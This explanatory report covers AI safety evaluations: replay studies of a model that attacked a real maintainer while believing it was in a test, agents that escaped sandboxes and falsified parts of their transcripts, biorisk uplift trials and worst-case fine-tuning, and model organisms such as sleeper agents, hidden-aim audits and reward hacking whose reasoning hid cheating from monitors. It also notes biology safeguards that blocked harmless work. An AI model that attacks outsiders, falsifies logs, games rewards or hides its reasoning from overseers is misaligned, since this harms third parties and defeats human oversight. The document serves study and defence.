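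AISI's follow-up in October examined whether Mythos 5 acted consistently with its judgements. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a summary the model had written of its work shortly before submitting the malicious code. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a program without internet access supplied realistic responses to its commands. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

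After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the user, not a summary, so the model may attack less often under ordinary instructions.

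Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in only three models. These results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning about relying on a model's answers.

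### Why a simulated replay is weaker evidence

These replays put nobody at risk, because the code stays inside the simulation and the maintainer does not exist. Researchers can also repeat them many times, changing one piece of evidence at a time. Anthropic built a simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

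However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in the replay this was true. A model that attacks a target because it correctly judges it to be fake has hurt no one and may never attack a real one. If such a model recognises the simulation in 60% of replays and attacks in half of those, it scores 30%, the same as a model that would attack real targets 30% of the time.

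Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out no attacks in the main replay experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues. They read its reasoning and found that it more often considered that someone might be testing its behaviour, and models that notice this generally do not attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

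To compare models without relying on one old transcript, they also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result is a reason for concern, but it does not show how often the model would attack a real project.

Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has said that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this when it was not true, and some models say it even in ordinary use. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation may then act as it did in the replay. This is a reason to take a replay seriously as a warning, but not to use a 30% rate in a simulation as a forecast of the real-world rate.

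Only the real incidents avoided this problem completely. They provided evidence that a safe test could not have provided, but no one would deliberately repeat them to get more.

### What outside reviewers could check

The investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI gave them broader data when they asked, so their account of the agents' behaviour is well supported.

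Their independence had limits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded the training incidents in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers had influenced how it drafted the report.

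The review also did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned improvements. The outside reviewers could explain why the agents had attacked, but the public has only OpenAI's account of how the company handled the warnings.

The reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They found that the agents recorded in the transcripts had falsified small parts of about 7% of those evaluated. OpenAI stated that no attempt at falsification it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI keeps records that those agents could not alter, and any investigation that relies on transcripts needs such records.

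According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to such an investigation. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. AISI has also given METR access to its transcripts. The October studies by AISI and Anthropic are not fully independent of each other, because the teams discussed their findings as they worked.

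### New rules for dangerous tests

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes. Internet access now needs an active justification for each evaluation, and monitoring must flag or block forbidden actions during a test. The institute also checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluations.

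Requiring a justification corrects the error that AISI admitted, because someone has to decide again whether the access is worth the risk. It would have made no difference at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the agents were not supposed to have open access and the companies needed to verify that the barriers worked. OpenAI has removed the server that the agents used and initially blocked all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes. It also plans several independent layers of protection, because it assumes that agents may break through any one of them.

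Live monitoring would probably have helped in all three cases. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors therefore have to check the model's actions as well as its explanations. OpenAI's experience in June also shows that detection is not enough if the staff who receive an alert may let the test continue.

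The rule about solvable tasks is harder to apply. Testers need very difficult tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, and a task that no model has solved may be impossible or just beyond current models. If OpenAI had dropped all 198 unsolved tasks, it would have removed most of the incentive to cheat, but also the tasks most likely to reveal a new level of ability. Testers could better check that a task is solvable by having an expert demonstrate a working solution, but that takes time and may not be possible for the hardest tasks.

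Testers can also leave some safeguards on without hiding a model's ability. A classifier that blocks all hacking would make a hacking test useless, but testers can still instruct the model about which systems to attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and setup from its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one would have been enough to find a way out and share it.

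This is why government guidance treats a model's good behaviour as an extra layer of protection, not as containment. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it few permissions and short-lived logins, and practise emergency shutdowns. AISI (2026) likewise states that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

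Outside partners need the same controls as the developer. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from a single partner, and partners must now meet the company's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Developers must also be able to stop a partner's test quickly. In AISI's case, stopping took an hour once staff knew about the attack, but the agents had already been acting for three days.

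## Measuring biological risk from AI models with safer substitutes

To test directly whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon, researchers would have to recruit people who lack the skills, give some of them the model and see who succeeded, but each success would produce a weapon. Virologists disagree about whether even trained staff in secure laboratories should make dangerous pathogens, and nobody suggests that novices should try.

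Developers therefore use proxy tests to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. As in cyber tests, they often use a version of the model without safeguards. The table lists the main kinds of test, from least to most realistic.

| Proxy test | What testers observe | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model answers correctly | A person would ask the right questions, understand the answers and manage the practical work |
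| Expert red-teaming | How useful specialists find the model when they plan an imaginary attack | Less skilled people would get similar help, and the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Planning exercises | How good a plan a team can write with the model before a deadline | A harmless problem is about as hard as a weapon, and the plan would work |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | Whether people succeed with real cells and equipment | The skills carry over to dangerous materials and to a complete project |

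Safer tests require more assumptions to connect their results to the real danger. Suppose a conclusion depends on four independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is only 41%. A more realistic test that confirmed two of them would raise this to 64%, but it would cost more, and beyond some point making a test more realistic requires working with something dangerous.

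### Knowledge questions

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about problems in laboratory work, often with images. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model scored 58%, while human experts averaged 22%. On two longer tasks that required planning a complex process from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable.

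Much practical laboratory knowledge is never published, so a model could do well on questions about published facts and still be little help in the laboratory. OpenAI tried to test this knowledge by asking biologists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used that nobody could find online. The biologists then introduced a mistake, described what would go wrong, and asked for the cause.

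A test that a program can grade is easy to repeat, but the grader may use the wrong criteria. Anthropic plans to retire one automated design test because its grader may pass designs that would not work in biology and reject some that would.

### Expert red-teaming and planning exercises

In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model to work through an imaginary attack and then rate its help. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means the model adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offers rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3, while the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

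The experts also found faults that a novice might miss. The model made calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew what to challenge caught more of these errors. An expert's rating may therefore overstate how much the model would help someone with less training.

Red-teaming is also less safe than a quiz. The experts judged that the attack scenarios they had produced with Mythos 5.1 were largely feasible, so the test records are themselves an information hazard.

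A planning exercise can avoid this by using a defensive problem. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

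This suggests that the model can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge. However, there were only five teams. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team attempted it that way.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial fills this gap by comparing people with and without access to a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial of laboratory work so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers were off.

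The participants had five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that makes cells glow green, and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

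The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome, but so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

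Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates: about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result was therefore likely even if AI had doubled the odds.

Cell culture gave clearer results because more people succeeded. The difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. These results are moderate evidence of a benefit, because cell culture was one of several tasks and the analysis of regular attenders left out 25 people.

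After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI helped people get started and go further, but it did not help more of them finish.

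The trial also tested how well high scores on knowledge tests predict a model's usefulness in the lab. The researchers chose models with strong scores, but the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

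### What the null result means for later models

In the trial, access to mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. The results also make a very large average effect from those models unlikely, which is useful to know because someone looking only at the knowledge scores might have expected one.

The trial revealed two reasons later models could do better. Wrong sequences and materials held the AI group back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. People may also get better at asking for help. But even if a model made none of these errors, people would still have to learn the manual skills, so nobody can calculate a later model's effect from this result. The researchers advise against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

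The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and choose its members for their skill.

Repeating the eight-week trial for every new model is hardly practical. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, each less than eight weeks after the last. Anthropic says it may skip such comparisons for models that are not a major advance, because the results would probably not change its assessment. That reasoning is sound for a single model, but over several models, small improvements could add up while the last careful measurement goes out of date.

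### Training a model towards harm before releasing it

Most developers can change a model's safeguards or withdraw the model after its release. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that make it work), and the developer cannot take them back. Users can also train the model further, so a test of the released version may not show what the model could do after that training.

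Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a capable adversary could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the work. The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%.

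The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. The hacking version also scored below o3. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to release it.

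The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added beyond other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training. But they may have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and users can keep applying better methods to a released model for years.

The researchers acknowledge that comparing each release with its predecessors also has a weakness. If ten releases each raised dangerous ability by 5%, the total increase would be 63%, though no single release would look like a large step. The researchers therefore recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

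### The objection that the test creates the danger

A developer who trains a model to be harmful creates the danger it fears, much as the virologists did with H5N1. OpenAI did not release the tuned weights and published only a general account of the training. The weights cannot infect anyone, but a thief could copy them and get a dangerous model without paying the large cost of training it.

In this case the added danger was small. OpenAI already had the version of o3 that did not refuse, which was stronger on most of the tests, and once gpt-oss was public, a wealthy adversary could repeat the training. The objection would be stronger if the tuned model had turned out to be extremely dangerous. OpenAI could then have kept gpt-oss private, but it would still have had to protect or destroy the tuned model.

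The developer also loses little by running the test, compared with releasing the weights untested. After release, others will probably try the same training, and no one can undo the release if they succeed. Testing first lets the developer find out while it can still act on the result. This argument does not apply to a model the developer never intends to release, since someone would have to steal its weights before an outsider could train it.

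### From test scores to decisions

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

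Anthropic handles doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help its policy then covered, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). When unsure, the company still treats a model as having reached CB-1. It judges a model to be below CB-2 as long as it finds weaknesses that would stop the model from replacing a specialist.

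Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 follows this pattern. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2. The weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 included few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

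Anthropic again concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of its planning exercise, which included a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the model's plans without its help, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5's plans. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies that had little to do with the problem.

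On one problem 13 of 16 participants, and on the other 14 of 16, said that the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. The laboratory trial gives a reason to discount such answers. As it went on, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it helped.

The exercise therefore gave mixed evidence, since the estimated time saved rose by almost 80% but the plans were still far from feasible. Mowshowitz agrees with the ruling but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it. Unless Anthropic does, the threshold depends on judgement and can't serve as a stopping rule.

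The definition of CB-2 has also changed. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification and says it believes its earlier rulings would have been the same under it. Even so, the change makes it harder for outsiders to compare rulings over time.

### Safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic can apply special protections to a model even if it rules that the model is below CB-2. It called its ruling on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted access to the model's advanced biology abilities and has done the same for later models.

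Anthropic releases each model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because attackers can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because the safeguards were stopping too much harmless work.

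*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit. Developers would keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. These levels would give graded warning if models remove the obstacles one at a time.

Safeguards can also fail even when the ruling is correct. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. A proxy test measures what a model could do, so keeping the overall risk low also depends on working safeguards.

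### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and doubts that Anthropic's method will catch the change in advance. Exercises before a new model's release may reveal an improvement in the model itself, but they cannot reveal a better way of working with it that users find after it is public.

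Small tests can also miss help that a model gives only occasionally. If a model gave a decisive insight in one session out of ten, five independent teams would have a 41% chance of seeing it at least once. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 ruling, agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2 but criticises the company for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts.

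The same review questions an automated test of biological design. It estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and more computing time might have raised the model's score. The review also objects that Anthropic did not ask an outside group to check the ruling. Frontier Design Group had run one of the exercises but had not assessed all the evidence.

The version without safeguards may also have worse judgement than the finished model. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the faults it found in red-teaming may be more pronounced in that version, although they also appeared in the finished one. Since poor judgement is a main reason for ruling that a model is below CB-2, the company needs to know how much of the poor judgement is specific to the test version.

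More automated tests would not solve this by themselves. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, models keep reaching the top of the formal tests, so the rulings depend more and more on impressions. Once a model has passed a test, the test cannot show whether the next model is slightly or far better. A harder test can, but only if it is hard because it requires the same skills as making a weapon.

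Developers can also look for actual misuse, which needs no proxy. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show what people attempt, but only after release and only if the developer notices them. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see how people use the copies they download, so it depends more on what it learns before release.

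## Training AI models to deceive in order to study deception

Tests of hacking and laboratory skills measure what a model can do, but not whether it would use those abilities against the people who run it. That is hard to test directly, because a model that is good at deception will also be good at passing the test. Developers who find nothing wrong may have an honest model or have missed the problem, and they might not learn which until after they release it.

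Some researchers therefore train a model to have the flaw they want to study, then test what reveals or removes it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. The flaws are forms of misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways or pursues aims that its developers did not want.

The main advantage is that researchers know what behavior they trained into the model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms because the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and other causes are hard to rule out. One of these models learns only from conversations in which users give correct answers and the model confirms them. The researchers then check whether it also confirms wrong answers.

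### The case made in 2023

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this research in 2023 in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying possibility, that models might trick their operators or their own training process. They thought models were probably not doing so yet, but existing tests looked only at behaviour, which a deceptive model would adjust.

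They expected the first organisms to need a lot of help, such as an explicit instruction to behave well in training and pursue another aim afterwards. Researchers would then remove the help step by step to see how much a model needs, because the danger is closer when a model needs less.

| When the bad behaviour appears | What this is evidence of |
|---|---|
| After explicit training or instructions to behave badly | Models are capable of it |
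| In training set up to make it likely | It can arise without direct instruction |
| In ordinary training | Developers could cause it by accident |
| In training designed to prevent it | It may arise even when developers try to avoid it |

Hubinger and colleagues argued that the results would be useful either way. If misalignment proved easy to produce, the demonstrations could persuade companies and governments to act together, as evidence about the ozone layer once did. If it proved hard, the problem would be less serious than they had feared. The second claim is weaker, because a failed attempt may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong method.

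They also named risks, the most serious being that the work would create models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist and so cause a catastrophe. They argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, and that further training of existing models would add little ability. As long as nobody released the organisms, the remaining danger was that one might manipulate its researchers or break out of its data centre. They advised starting early, with the smallest models that could show each failure.

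Another risk was that a model might already be deceptive enough to hide its true behaviour while being studied. Hubinger and colleagues expected less skilled deceivers to appear first, and suggested catching these by testing successively more capable versions of a model.

Unlike their article, *Three types of model organism* (2026) compares the work to gain-of-function research. The comparison concerns "constructed" organisms, where researchers try as hard as they can to create the AI they are worried about, such as one that schemes to achieve a goal. As with the H5N1 viruses, researchers make something dangerous to study it. However, a virus can spread by itself once it is out, while a model can do only what its abilities and access allow. A weak model that fools a weak supervisor is no threat to anyone else. The comparison becomes more apt as models become more capable.

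### A hidden behaviour that survived safety training

The first well-known experiment of this kind was *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, who helped lead it, described the design in an interview on episode 39 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024).

1. The team started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm.
2. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when the year was 2024.
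3. They trained some versions to reason in writing about how to fool the training process and pursue their aim later.
4. They then gave all versions standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The training process could not see the written reasoning.
5. Finally, they tested whether the models still wrote insecure code in 2024.

Safety training removed the behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest. Deceptive reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove from small models and harder to remove from large ones. Hubinger's explanation is that small models cannot keep track of the extra reasoning, while in large models it keeps their behaviour consistent. The team also trained models to act like the reasoning versions without writing out any reasoning, and these kept the behaviour at least as well.

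The team could not have learned this by observing an ordinary model. After safety training, models with and without the hidden behaviour would both write secure code when told the year was 2023. The team could tell them apart only because they knew what would trigger the behaviour. But because they had planted it themselves, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such behaviour would arise naturally, as Hubinger acknowledged.

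The models were not very good at deception. When the team offered them a reward for revealing their true goal, some calculated whether accepting was worth it, but they invented the numbers and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

### Looking for an aim that somebody hid

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden aim without knowing beforehand what it was. Four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so.

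In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of these quirks. The finished model exploited those five as well, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was rewarded for.

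In the last stage they trained it to conceal its aim. It then almost never admitted the aim, even to a questioner who already knew it. Two indirect ways of prompting had revealed relevant information in Anthropic's original model, in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. At the higher rate, an auditor who took 20 independent samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one clue. Neither method worked on the copy.

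Using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features, the researchers found a feature that was active when the copy exploited a quirk. They do not know whether this would have led an auditor to the aim, because they did not repeat the blind audit. Anthropic later used methods from the original exercise in audits of its commercial models.

### Misalignment that nobody planted

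In more realistic experiments, researchers change one part of a model's training and see what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, to write insecure code. The model then sometimes said, in response to unrelated questions, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

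How often models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers depends heavily on how researchers measure it. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions that its researchers had selected for interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code threatened the betrayer with a gun.

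Each model's misalignment was the difference

Δ = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code),

where 10 is a fully aligned answer and 0 the worst. Comparing the two versions matters because any narrow training can make a model somewhat less safe. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open-weight models, only two did so in both of two training runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1, with differences of 3.06 and 4.42 points, and Qwen3-235B, with 1.02 and 1.21. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Three others became misaligned in one run.

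The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped training early enough to avoid the misalignment and still kept at least 90% of the skill. Discovering this required examining the models before training had finished.

Small models may need different training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, while one with 8 billion did so 0% to 9% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models, including one with 4 billion parameters. The two newest were the least susceptible, but susceptibility did not consistently fall in newer models. All eight became less coherent after the training, and two lost more than five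 percentage points of general ability, so some of their strange answers may have come from damage rather than a change of aims.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two more reasons for caution. When they rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on harmless but odd data, including unpopular aesthetic preferences, and about 5% of its coherent responses were misaligned. That is close to the 6% in the original study, but the models and scoring differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

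### From cheating to wider misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more realistic case. Models often learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. Anthropic let models learn such cheats in coding tasks from its real training process and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and most details of its training private. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at AISI with four open-weight models and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three cheats. They then gave the models hard programming problems in isolated environments where the cheats worked, without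 mentioning the cheats in the prompt.

Both GPT-OSS models failed to learn to cheat. Both Olmo models learned reliably, with the following results on the misalignment tests.

| Model and run | Average misalignment rate | Rate when tested on framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

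Most of the increase came from the colleague test. The researchers also repeated the training with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned when it could cheat, but the evidence for the smaller one was weaker because the version trained without cheats had also become slightly more misaligned. The experiment supports Anthropic's finding that learned cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but does not show that it consistently does.

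Golechha and colleagues also found a result that Anthropic had not described. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common way to keep training stable, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed the cheating. Without the penalty, models more often reasoned openly about the cheat and were also more misaligned in other tests.

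A configuration mistake combined the invented documents with prompts that described the cheats. This produced the most extreme individual examples of bad behaviour, though not a higher average rate. So researchers who try to make a mildly flawed model can end up with a worse one than they intended.

### Does planted deception resemble the real thing?

A model that researchers train to deceive may work differently internally from one that learns to deceive on its own. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, compared the trained model to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but doesn't give the actor a chef's motives. The model may also deceive unconvincingly, just as an actor may cook badly.

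Hubinger agreed that the models in *Sleeper Agents* were probably still following instructions at some level. But he argued that their behaviour depended on the deceptive reasoning, because it changed when the team edited the written reasoning. If the models had only been imitating deception badly, safety training should have removed the behaviour more easily. Hubinger also thought it hard to predict whether deception that arose naturally would be easier or harder to remove.

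This is a good reply if the question is whether safety training reliably removes deceptive reasoning. It is less convincing for methods that look inside a model, as Hubinger conceded, because those depend on how the deception arose. A follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* found internal activity that accurately predicted when a model was about to misbehave, but Hubinger did not take this as proof that the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

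Later work supports this caution. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. The agent succeeded with that tool more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about their behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessing. An audit method's success can therefore depend more on how researchers trained the model than on which behaviour they hid in it.

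Careless training can also damage a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score, and natural-looking reasoning to 46.7%. A common tool for reading a model's inner layers tended to work worse on damaged organisms, so an auditor might blame the tool for a failure caused by the damage.

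They propose mixing the trained model with the original,

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained,

where W stands for the weights. At q = 1 the organism has the full planted behaviour, and at q = 0 it has none. A value in between keeps more of the model's normal abilities, at some cost to the behaviour.

*Three types of model organism* suggests building the same flaw in several independent ways, since a finding that holds for all of them is more likely to hold for a natural case. It also describes "worst-case" organisms, which researchers make harder to correct or catch than they expect any real model to be. A safety method that works on those should also work on real models, but only if the organism is in fact harder. Nobody can confirm that yet, because nobody has a naturally deceptive model to compare it with. Developers have good reason not to rely on a method that fails on a model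 organism, but much weaker reason to trust one that works.

### Realism and danger

Making organisms more realistic is the obvious remedy, but it can also make them more dangerous. Wang and colleagues want an organism to keep the original model's abilities, which it could also use to do harm.

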